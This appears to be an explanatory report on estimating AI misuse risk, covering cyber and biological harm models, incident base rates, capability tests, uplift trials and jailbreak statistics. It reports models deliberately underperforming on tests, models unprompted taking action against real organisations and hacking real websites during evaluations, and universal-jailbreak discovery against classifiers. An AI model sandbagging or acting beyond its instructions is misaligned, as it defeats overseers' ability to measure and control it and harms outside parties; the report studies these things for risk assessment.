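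For phishing, for example, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI. A model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 20%, or 16 million attempts. Of these, 12% would succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $19.2 billion. The ten types together come to $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through an ordinary online service.

This calculation applies AI's higher success rate only to the added attempts. Anterola and colleagues assume that 10% of phishing attempts succeed without AI. If the original 80 million attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion. Changing the assumption about which attackers use AI would therefore nearly double the largest entry in the calculation.

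Anterola and colleagues next multiply the total by an exposure factor for each way of releasing the model, with public access set at 1. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, exposure would have to fall to 1/67.9 of the public level, or about 1.5%. The table shows their estimates for five kinds of release, and the last column shows how the figures change if cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion a year.

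| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | With lower or higher cybercrime costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| The public, online | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| The public, online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

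According to the table, vetting customers would be enough to stay below $1 billion, but this result depends on exposure factors that are Anterola and colleagues' own prior estimates, not measurements. They assume that vetting cuts exposure to 0.1% of the public level for the least skilled attackers and 9% for the most skilled. They therefore treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test, and don't claim that any existing vetting system achieves it. The attempts, success rates and costs for the ten types are also their own figures, which they adjusted until the baseline added up to $500 billion.

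A separate problem is that the $1 billion limit, which Anterola and colleagues take from California's SB 53, applies to a single incident, but they compare it with a total for the whole year. About 73% of their $67.9 billion total comes from the lower tiers of attack, such as phishing and simple malware, where no single attack causes close to $1 billion in harm. A model could add tens of billions of dollars of harm through such attacks without causing one catastrophe as the law defines it. They acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

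For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to give any figure. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, but assign no values to the number of attempts or the harm per success. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, and no single test is hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover all the stages. Large gains in planning may have little effect on the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain difficult. The Centre for the Governance of AI's bioterrorism report gives a figure, but only by assuming a hypothetical increase in attackers' abilities.

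### How small changes to the inputs add up

Because the factors multiply, someone who wants a lower total can get one without entering any number that looks wrong. Suppose a developer reduces each of the four step probabilities in the invented example by a fifth. The chances with AI fall from 0.6, 0.48, 0.36 and 0.6 to 0.48, 0.38, 0.29 and 0.48. A reviewer would struggle to show that any of the new numbers was too low, but 0.8 to the fourth power is about 0.41, so the total falls by 59%. With ten steps, the same reduction to each would lower the total by 89%.

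The developer would also have to lower the baseline estimates for the steps, or AI would appear to make attackers slightly less likely to succeed. A subtler method is to leave the baseline alone and halve AI's estimated effect on each step, from a fifth to a tenth.

| Inputs | Harm without AI | Harm with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $12.0 million | $37.3 million | $25.3 million |
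| Every step reduced by a fifth | $4.9 million | $15.3 million | $10.4 million |
| Effect of AI on each step halved | $12.0 million | $26.4 million | $14.4 million |

An honest estimator can make errors as large as deliberate reductions, but some will probably raise the total and others lower it, so they partly cancel, whereas deliberate reductions all lower it. Wishful thinking can have the same effect, and an outsider who saw only the inputs could not tell it from deliberate reduction.

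Real models leave plenty of room for such choices. Anterola and colleagues varied the probability of success for two steps of one attack, moving through a network (0.50 to 0.80) and copying data out (0.70 to 0.95), across ranges they considered plausible. The attack's overall chance of success rose from about 5% to 12%. A developer could pick the low end of both ranges and defend each choice.

There is some evidence that a reviewer can catch false inputs. While working on the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. But this test involved only one reviewer, isolated changes, and a field with a lot of data. If a developer lowered every input a little, none would stand out, and a reviewer might do better to compare the total with an independent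 estimate.

### Correlated steps

A common criticism of these models is that they treat the steps of an attack as independent when they are not. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of four steps 80% of the time, while the other half complete each step 20% of the time. The average is 50% per step, and multiplying the four averages as if the steps were independent gives a 6% chance of success. The true figure is 21%, more than three times as high, because the skilled attackers succeed 41% of the time and the others almost never do.

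Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one takes account of the steps before it. Attackers who complete the first step are mostly skilled, so their chance of completing the second is 68%. The chance rises to 76% for the third step and 79% for the fourth, among attackers who get that far. Multiplying the four chances, before rounding, again gives 21%. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for conditional probabilities like these. But an expert must then imagine which attackers would have reached each step, and one who pictures a typical attacker instead will give too low a number.

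A Bayesian network deals with the problem more directly. It is a diagram in which each point stands for a variable, such as an attacker's skill, and arrows show which variables affect which others. If skill has an arrow to every step, the calculation accounts for the correlation between steps. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend such networks for setting limits on AI risk and illustrate them with phishing. They especially value being able to use new evidence about one variable to update the probabilities of all the variables connected to it. For instance, learning that an attacker has completed the first step raises the chance that the attacker is skilled from 50% to 80%.

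Murray and colleagues also use simplified Bayesian networks. Their networks leave out, for example, the likelihood that more people would attempt an attack as its chance of success rose. A fuller network would need many more probabilities, most of which would have to come from experts. Jackson and colleagues concede that there are not yet any objective data for validating a network for intolerable AI risks. They propose a series of partial tests, such as checking whether the network would have predicted new incidents from the information available beforehand.

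If an AI model's test scores understate its abilities, every factor that depends on those scores will be too low, so the errors could be correlated across every scenario. This can happen because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately did badly. Murray and colleagues expect that the possibility of understated scores would matter more than any other input if modellers represented it explicitly.

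### Missing scenarios

Models also omit attacks that nobody thought of or had time to study. If the estimates for the chosen scenarios are right and do not overlap, their sum is a lower bound on total harm, since missing scenarios can only add to it. Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favours familiar attacks, but argue that new kinds of attack probably make up only a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

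That defence is fair for a one-year estimate of ordinary cybercrime but less convincing for catastrophes, where unfamiliar attacks may be the main concern. Engineers sometimes add a "leak" term, a small probability that an attack succeeds by some route outside the model. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. In the invented example, a 1% leak would raise the baseline from $12 million to about $16 million. If the modelled routes to a catastrophe had a combined probability of only 1 in 10,000, a leak of 1 in 1,000 would make the total about eleven times as large. Estimating the modelled routes more carefully would then hardly change the total.

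### False detail

Breaking an attack into many steps can make an estimate look better founded than it is. Murray and colleagues describe a trade-off. Narrow questions are easier to answer, but an expert asked a broad one, such as whether a state could break into a network, will draw on everything known about such attacks, including methods that a list of steps would miss. Experts who answer separate narrow questions may also have different attacks in mind, so their combined answers may describe an attack that couldn't happen.

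Two detailed calculations of the same probability can differ widely. Anterola and colleagues estimated in two ways the chance that a model as capable as Mythos Preview completes a takeover of a company's network. The success rate in a simulated attack gave 60%, while multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps gave 8.4%. They used 60% and described the sevenfold gap as an open question. Using 8.4% would have reduced their total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

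Explicit numbers help people see exactly where they disagree. A rating of "high" would have hidden the gap between 60% and 8.4%. In the worm study, splitting up the risk showed that the main disputes were about states' willingness and mid-level attackers' skill, which gives researchers specific questions to investigate. But finding a disagreement doesn't settle it, and the extra detail doesn't make the total more accurate until someone collects better evidence.

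### Defenders who adapt

Companies and governments respond to new attacks and can also use AI, but the nine cyberattack models do not include this response. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Anterola and colleagues also leave defence out of their main figure, but test how much it could matter. If defenders used AI to prevent three-quarters of the added harm from simpler attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Preventing all of it would still leave about $18 billion from more advanced attacks.

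Leaving out defenders also makes a forecast harder to test. Murray and colleagues argue that if a risk model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, this would be significant evidence against the model. But the forecasters could reply that they were right about attackers and that defenders had improved. To rule out that reply, a developer would have to include the defenders' response in the estimate, or predict something that defenders affect less, such as how much an AI model will help participants in a controlled trial. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions of this second kind before such trials.

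## What do incident records say about how often misuse happens?

The baseline in a risk model usually starts from a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event happens in a defined population and period. Calculating a base rate requires a definition of the event, a count of cases and a denominator, such as the number of businesses that attackers could have hit. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) draws on a British government survey that has all three. In 2025, 43% of businesses said they had identified a cyber breach or attack in the past 12 months, and about 16% of those reported a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files. About 7% of all businesses therefore suffer such harm each year.

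The record also has to contain enough cases to estimate a rate precisely. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, a record with one case gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.025 to 5.6 cases per period, a factor of 220. It takes four cases to narrow the interval to within a factor of ten (1.1 to 10.2). With no cases in n periods, the record gives only an upper limit of about 3/n cases per period.

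### Cybercrime losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $20.9 billion, from just over a million complaints. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues used this estimate as their baseline, and it is about thirty times the FBI's figure for 2024.

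The estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues has three parts. For businesses, they multiply the two survey percentages by the average cost of a company's worst incident, £8,260, which gives about $726 per business. They triple this to allow for other incidents in the same year, then scale it up to all British businesses with employees, to the public sector and to the world economy, which gives about $200 billion. The tripling is a judgement, because the survey suggests that an affected business faces about 20 attacks a year and the multiplier could in principle be anything from 1 to 20. That range would put the total between about $60 billion and $1.2 trillion. They chose a low multiplier because the worst incident probably accounts for much of a year's damage.

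To estimate individuals' losses, they start with a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who lost an average of $49 each to six types of cybercrime. They adjust for inflation, divide by 30% (the six types' approximate share of cybercrime against individuals), and scale up to the world. This gives another $200 billion or so. But they also report that the six types' share had fallen to 14% by 2024, and dividing by 14% would give about $440 billion. The last part is $100 billion for defence, half of what the world spends on cybersecurity. They assume the other half pays for responding to attacks and is already counted in the business figure.

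Most of the thirtyfold gap comes from differences in what the two figures cover. About $225 billion of the $500 billion is spending on defence and recovery, which the FBI's figures largely leave out. For example, the $32 million in ransomware losses that the FBI reports for 2025, from more than 3,600 complaints, does not normally include lost business, wages or repairs. The remaining $275 billion is direct losses, about 17 times the FBI's figure. The world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one, which leaves a factor of 4.4 for unreported crimes.

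That factor implies that victims report about 23% of their losses by value. According to the head of IC3, 10% to 12% of American victims filed complaints in 2016. Both figures can be right if people who lose more money are more likely to report it.

Neither total is precise enough to show the effect of AI. A 20% rise in cybercrime would cost $100 billion a year, but the interval around the estimate of cybercrime's total annual cost is $900 billion wide. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025, but the totals do not show how much of the rise came from AI, from other changes in crime or from more victims coming forward. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete for anyone to directly detect an increase due to AI.

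The totals are also a poor guide to single catastrophes. Even the cost of a famous attack can be uncertain by a factor of ten. Lukosiute and colleagues give a high-end figure of $10 billion for the WannaCry worm, while the later worm study by Halstead and Righetti put it at about $1 billion. Some possible catastrophes would be far larger than anything in the record. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a catastrophic attack on the American power grid as a blackout of about 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far.

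### Biological and chemical attacks

Published counts of biological attacks differ mainly because researchers count different things. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found 123 biological events involving non-state groups between 1990 and 2020. The database they used includes plans and threats but leaves out crimes with no ideological motive. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites separate counts of bioterrorism and "biocrimes", and notes that many events in such records are hoaxes, threats or attacks without casualties. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites a count that covers only terrorist attacks.

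| Events counted | Source | Period | Number | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological events, including plans and threats | Tin and colleagues | 1990–2020 | 123 | 4.0 |
| Bioterrorism incidents | *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | 1972–2014 | 42 | 1.0 |
| Biocrimes | *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | 1990–2015 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Terrorist attacks | *From pandemics to preparedness* | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 |

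The highest rate is six times the lowest. A developer estimating AI misuse should include biocrimes, because a poisoner's motive doesn't affect whether a model helped. The developer should also look at which agents are involved. Ricin, a plant toxin that cannot spread from person to person, accounts for 51 of the 123 events in Tin and colleagues' count, and those events are of little use for estimating the risk of an epidemic.

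The estimated rate also depends on which years a developer uses. Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, found 32 chemical incidents in 2016 but only three to five a year in 2020 and 2021. A rate based on the later years would be six to ten times lower than one based on 2016.

Estimates of success vary even more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) takes figures from a database of plots in which someone apparently meant to release a chemical, biological or radiological agent. The paper excludes vague early plots and those meant only as threats.

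| Outcome | Chemical plots (387) | Biological plots (89) |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters used an agent | 214 (55%) | 23 (26%) |
| At least 100 casualties | 11 (3%) | None |

By contrast, Castro-Delgado and colleagues report that 78% of chemical incidents succeeded, meaning they caused damage. Their data leave out failed and undetected attempts, which pushes the percentage up. The "success rate" of chemical terrorism therefore ranges from 3% to 78%, depending on what counts as an attempt and as a success.

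Four of the 89 biological plots caused ten or more casualties. None caused 100 or more, so the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3.4% on the share of plots that do. But that zero depends on which cases the database includes. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars in Oregon and made about 750 people ill, so this attack cannot be among the 89.

Plots that fail quietly may leave no trace, so there are probably more attempts than any database shows, and a smaller share of them succeed. These errors cancel when a modeller multiplies attempts by the success rate, as long as both numbers come from the same record. Otherwise, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose a developer takes two published figures, 33 terrorist attacks in 50 years and the 26% of plots that led to the use of an agent, and multiplies them as if the attacks were attempts. It would expect one use every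 six years. But all 33 cases were already attacks, so the recorded rate is one every year and a half, about four times as high.

Unrecorded failed plots matter more when estimating AI's effect. Suppose that with AI, half of all biological plotters managed to use an agent. If the 89 known plots were the only ones, there would be about 22 more uses than the 23 on record. If there were 890 plots and the same 23 uses, there would be about 420 more.

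Researchers have to estimate how often the worst attacks happen by extrapolating from smaller ones. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) fitted a statistical curve to the severity of past attacks. It put the historical probability of a chemical or biological attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 at 2.3%, with a 90% interval from 0.0% to 8.5%. The top of that interval is at least 170 times the bottom, which must be below 0.05% to round to 0.0%.

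Observed frequencies cannot test a very low baseline either. The biological events in Tin and colleagues' 31-year record killed 19 people and injured 59 in total, so none of them started an epidemic. By the 3/n rule, zero epidemics in 31 years gives an upper limit of about 10% a year. The 0.15% baseline in the Centre for the Governance of AI's bioterrorism report is more than 60 times lower, so the record neither supports nor contradicts it.

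### Records of AI misuse

Victims, developers and journalists each supply different records. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams made up 71% of the $893 million. The FBI's comparison for older victims shows that it did not use an AI label in 2023 or 2024, so the data can't yet show a trend.

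These figures depend on what victims notice. Someone may recognise a cloned voice, but a company that receives a ransom note can rarely tell whether AI helped write the malicious code. Only 16 of the AI-related complaints concerned ransomware, and none of those reported a loss. Investment scams cost victims more than $8 billion in total, of which $632 million was reported as AI-related. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap does not demonstrate it, because the figures would be the same if the other 93% of losses came from scams that used no AI.

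Developers can see how people use their models, but usually not what happens afterwards. Some publish cases they have disrupted, as Anthropic did in its September 2026 threat-intelligence report. In November 2025, the company had described a spying campaign in which an attacker used Claude to search victims' databases and sort the stolen information by value. Such cases show that a kind of misuse is possible and how it works. To estimate a base rate from them, an outsider would need to know how many cases the company found, how many it published and how much use it monitored.

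A company can only report the misuse it detects, so a gap like the one in Anthropic's biological filters can hide misuse. The company then chooses which detected cases to publish. It may withhold a case for good reasons, such as a police investigation or the risk of teaching other attackers, or because the case is embarrassing. A developer that catches 1,000 of 10,000 malicious users may publish a longer report than one that catches all of its 100, while a developer that doesn't monitor for misuse has no cases to report. Developers normally can't see any misuse of models that people download and run on their own computers.

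Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, so they over-represent visible, newsworthy events such as a deepfake of a politician. A failed attempt to get help with a pathogen would seldom appear. The collections include accidents and faulty decisions as well as misuse. State laws now require developers to report certain safety incidents, which will add another record, but calculating a rate of misuse also requires a denominator, such as the total number of uses.

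These records alone are not enough to estimate what share of misuse they miss, because that requires an independent estimate of the total. A developer could estimate the total for its own service by having people read a random sample of the conversations its filters did not flag. Suppose the filters catch 900 malicious conversations out of 10 million, and reviewers find three more in a sample of 100,000 unflagged ones. That suggests about 300 missed cases and a detection rate of 75%. But with only three cases in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 94%. A sample of that size would probably contain no cases of biological misuse, which is much rarer.

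### How much the AI contributed

Even a complete list of attacks that involved AI would not measure uplift, the harm that would not have happened without AI. If AI made every scam in the FBI's $893 million AI-related total 20% more likely to succeed, a sixth of that total, or about $150 million, would be additional harm, but if none of the scams could have worked without AI, the full $893 million would be. An investigator who finds a criminal's chat logs learns what the criminal asked, but still has to guess what the criminal would have done without the answers.

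With large numbers of cases, researchers could compare attackers who use AI with similar attackers who do not. That comparison is becoming harder as more criminals adopt AI. Those who still avoid it may be less skilled or less ambitious, so AI would not be the only difference between the groups. In an experiment, researchers can create a comparison group without AI. Gupta and colleagues, for example, gave theirs only internet access through a traditional search engine, a condition that researchers cannot impose on real criminals.

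Existing baselines already mix data from before and after AI was in wide use. Anterola and colleagues label the $500 billion a "no-AI" baseline, but it combines a 2020 survey of individuals, from before chatbots were widely used, with a 2025 survey of businesses. AI may therefore have caused some of the harm in the baseline, in which case subtracting the baseline from current losses would understate AI's effect.

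A developer can fix its baseline at a past date, as OpenAI does with 2021, but the comparison becomes more speculative each year because defences, targets and criminal methods would have changed even without AI. If it uses a moving baseline instead, the comparison misses harm that has built up over time. Suppose five successive models each raise the yearly cost of cybercrime by 4% over the level before their release. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase, but together the models raise the cost by 22%, or about $110 billion.

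Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-generated code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the number of people employed by fraud operations. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether the combined evidence pointed to, say, a 20% increase in damage. These signs can show that criminals are adopting AI, but experts would still have to judge how much damage it adds.

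### What is known to within a factor of ten

The table gives the range for each quantity. The ranges for plots are 95% intervals that account for chance variation but not for plots missing from the database.

| Quantity | Range | Within a factor of ten? |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide | $100 billion to $1 trillion | Just |
| Recorded biological events per year | 0.7 to 4.0, depending on the definition | Yes |
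| Share of chemical plots with at least 100 casualties | 1.4% to 5% | Yes |
| Share of biological plots with at least 10 casualties | 1.2% to 11% | Just |
| Share of biological plots with at least 100 casualties | 0% to about 3.4% | No |
| Historical probability of a chemical or biological attack on the scale of 11 September | 0.0% to 8.5% | No |
| Harm that AI has added to cybercrime | No usable estimate | No |

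There are not yet any cases of AI-enabled mass-casualty terrorism to count. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats such an attack as still to come and offers nine falsifiable predictions about how it may happen. A developer can therefore use incident records to estimate roughly how many biological attacks are attempted, but it needs other evidence to estimate the chance that an attempt causes mass casualties and how much its model raises that chance.

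## Can capability tests and red-team results be turned into probabilities?

Developers try to supply that evidence by testing their models. Capability tests measure whether a model can do a task, and uplift trials measure how much it helps a person do one. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, measures how often safeguards let harmful help through. All these tests produce fractions, such as 2 successes in 10 runs. Each fraction estimates the probability only of the event the testers counted, under the conditions they set.

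### What ten runs can show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has models attack a simulated company network (a cyber range). A complete attack takes 32 steps. In AISI's 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

Ten runs leave a wide margin of error. If GPT-5.5's true success rate were 2.5%, it would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding two or more times in ten runs, and if the true rate were 56%, only a 2.5% chance of succeeding two or fewer times. The range between these two rates is the exact 95% confidence interval. The table gives this interval for several results and shows how much it would narrow if the same share of 100 runs succeeded.

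| Share of runs that succeed | Interval with 10 runs | Interval with 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–31% | 0–4% |
| 10% | 0.3–45% | 5–18% |
| 20% (GPT-5.5) | 3–56% | 13–29% |
| 60% (Mythos Preview) | 26–88% | 50–70% |

A developer whose model failed all ten runs could not claim a success rate below 5%, because a model with a 5% success rate would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time. By the 3/n rule, that claim would need about 60 failures in a row. The AISI results also don't firmly establish that Mythos Preview is the better attacker. If the two models were equally able, their eight successes in 20 runs would be split at least this unevenly about 17% of the time.

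Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards once the lower end of the exact interval for a model's success rate is above zero. A single success triggers this rule however many runs the testers do, so a developer can reduce the chance of triggering it by testing less. A model with a 1% success rate has a 10% chance of triggering it in ten runs and a 63% chance in 100. A better rule would require the safeguards unless the developer can show that the success rate is below some limit, such as 10%. That would take about 30 runs without a success, so a developer with a weak model would gain by testing more.

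The success rate also depends on how much computing the testers allow. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested seven earlier models on the same range. Performance kept rising as they allowed the models more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. An attacker can also try again. If each run has a 20% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 67%. In a real network, though, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders and end the attack.

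Anterola and colleagues consider the range the best public proxy for this kind of ability, but not a direct estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Every run starts from the same entry point, so the result leaves out the chance of getting into the network. If an attacker had a 44% chance of getting in, a 60% success rate from that point would mean a 26% chance of success overall. The range also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which probably makes it easier to attack than a well-guarded company.

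These differences help explain why Anterola and colleagues got 60% from the range but only 8.4% from multiplying separate steps. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because 8.4% is far below the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval. The two methods appear to measure different things, and more runs on the range would not show which is closer to a real attack.

A later AISI evaluation had more runs, but its overall rate combines results from several models. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), AISI ran one challenge 122 times in late July, giving the models internet access. In ten of those runs (8%, with an interval of about 4% to 15%), a model took action against real people or organisations without being told to. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 separate actions, so the 8% average may not describe any of the models. Nobody can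 calculate a rate for Mythos 5 without knowing how many of the runs used it. The actions also fall outside misuse, since no person intended them.

### Does the model help people?

A capable model may still add little to what a person can do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. That is evidence of the model's ability, but to learn whether a novice could do those tasks with its help, researchers have to compare novices who have the model with novices who don't.

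Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts using only the internet had also taken four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models.

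The results were much weaker in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of producing a virus from genetic material. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

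The main result doesn't rule out that AI helped, because so few people in either group finished: four out of 77 and five out of 76. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have cut the completion rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripled it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

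Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated the increase for a typical task at about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect on risk depends on how a developer applies this ratio. Suppose the developer starts from a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, the baseline in the Centre for the Governance of AI's bioterrorism report. If the ratio applies once, to the whole attack, the chance becomes 0.21%, with an interval from 0.11% to 0.39%. If it applies separately to each of five tasks, the developer has to raise it to the fifth power, which gives a central estimate of about 5 times the baseline and an interval from about 0.2 to more than 120 times.

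The top of that second interval is unrealistic because more than half the internet group could already grow cells, and multiplying their success rate by that ratio would put it above 100%. Even the more modest calculation assumes that unpaid terrorists with months to prepare would gain as much as trial participants, and that help with these tasks carries over to the rest of the attack.

The results of Anthropic's own two-day planning trial are even harder to convert into probabilities. The average score rose from 25% without AI to 63% with it, but these scores measure the quality of a written plan, and a plan that scores 63% does not have a 63% chance of working. Every participant in both groups made critical errors. If one critical error is enough to make an attack fail, the success rate was zero in both groups, and the 2.53-fold increase in scores does not correspond to any increase in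 successful attacks. The increase may still be an early warning, since people who make fewer mistakes this year may make none with next year's model.

Averages can also miss the people who matter most. Anthropic's August risk report cites an uplift of 1.42 times from a study of 2025 models. Mowshowitz argues that a general speed-up of this size is much less worrying than AI that enables people to do something they could not do before. He suggests that some attackers may have only one or two obstacles left, which a single conversation could remove. If 1 person in 100 were in that position, a group of 77 would have a 46% chance of containing none of them.

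Much of the published evidence on uplift for cyberattacks comes from case studies. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) assesses uplift by the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Unlike trials, these cases involve real criminals and victims, but they have no comparison group. Controlled trials should be easier in this field than in biology, because a cyber range provides a harmless target and an exact count of the steps participants complete.

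### Why a failure rate is not a risk

Many uplift trials use models without safeguards, so a developer also needs to know how often an attacker could get that unrestricted help. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1 harmful request in 10,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

If each misuse attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% for 100 attempts, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. A service with hundreds of millions of users could easily receive 10,000 such attempts.

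Attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their unsuccessful attempts and from each other. If a safeguard's failure rate stayed at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 5,000 attempts would be 39%. If the rate doubled after every 1,000 attempts, the chance would be more than 95%. A tester who sends 10,000 prepared requests and counts the safeguard's failures measures only the starting rate.

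On the other hand, one failure is rarely enough for a catastrophe, because an attacker probably needs correct answers to many questions. If the attacker needed 20 answers and had a separate 1 in 100 chance of getting each, the chance of getting all 20 would be 1 in 10⁴⁰. But if the attacker found one method that worked on every question, which developers call a universal jailbreak, the first success would lead to the other 19. The average failure rate could be the same in both cases, so it can't capture this difference.

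Anthropic therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and measures the effort needed to find one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes an early test of classifiers, which are separate AI filters that check what goes into and comes out of a model. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the discovery rate is about one per 1,000 hours of testing.

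In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a revised version of the system. Within a week, 339 participants had found one universal jailbreak, and another that came close, in about 3,700 hours of attempts. This is consistent with the earlier result of no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, since a rate of one per 1,000 hours would have produced three or four in the public test. But it shows that the earlier result was not evidence that the system could not be broken.

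A rate per hour of effort is easier to convert into a probability than a rate per request. If the rate were one discovery per 3,700 hours and 1,000 people each spent ten hours trying, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be about 93%. But both inputs are uncertain. One discovery in 3,700 hours is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000, and nobody knows how many hours real attackers spend.

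The rate also depends on the testers' skill. Mowshowitz gathers from Anthropic's August report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. A developer that relied on a weaker team would report a lower failure rate for the same safeguard. Some developers report no rate at all. Anthropic concluded from its tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that breaking their cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". An outsider can't tell from this how often to expect a break.

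### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

Some failures are so rare that a test of normal size will almost certainly miss them. Mowshowitz mentions an Anthropic evaluation that unintentionally gave models internet access 141,006 times. On three occasions, a model hacked a real website, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a test with 1,000 runs would have a 98% chance of producing no such incident.

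*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a way to predict rare failures from a small test. A model's answers vary, so the same request may produce a refusal 99,999 times and a harmful answer once. The paper calls the chance of the harmful answer the request's "elicitation probability". In an ordinary test, a tester who asks once and gets a refusal can't tell whether that chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. For a specific harmful text, however, the tester can calculate the chance directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the text to appear.

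Jones and colleagues then analyze the riskiest requests in the sample using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records. The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually effective request. The researchers found that the negative logarithm of this highest probability shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

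Suppose, using invented numbers, that the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000,000 among 100 requests and 1 in 100,000 among 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 11.5, a fall of one-sixth. Repeating that one-sixth fall for each further tenfold increase in requests gives 9.6, 8.0 and 6.7, which convert back into the last three probabilities in the table.

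| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 780 | Forecast |

If a developer tested 1,000 requests and assumed that the worst case was 1 in 100,000, its estimate would be too low by a factor of more than 100 after a million requests. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the riskiest requests within a single sample. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours including giving instructions for dangerous chemicals.

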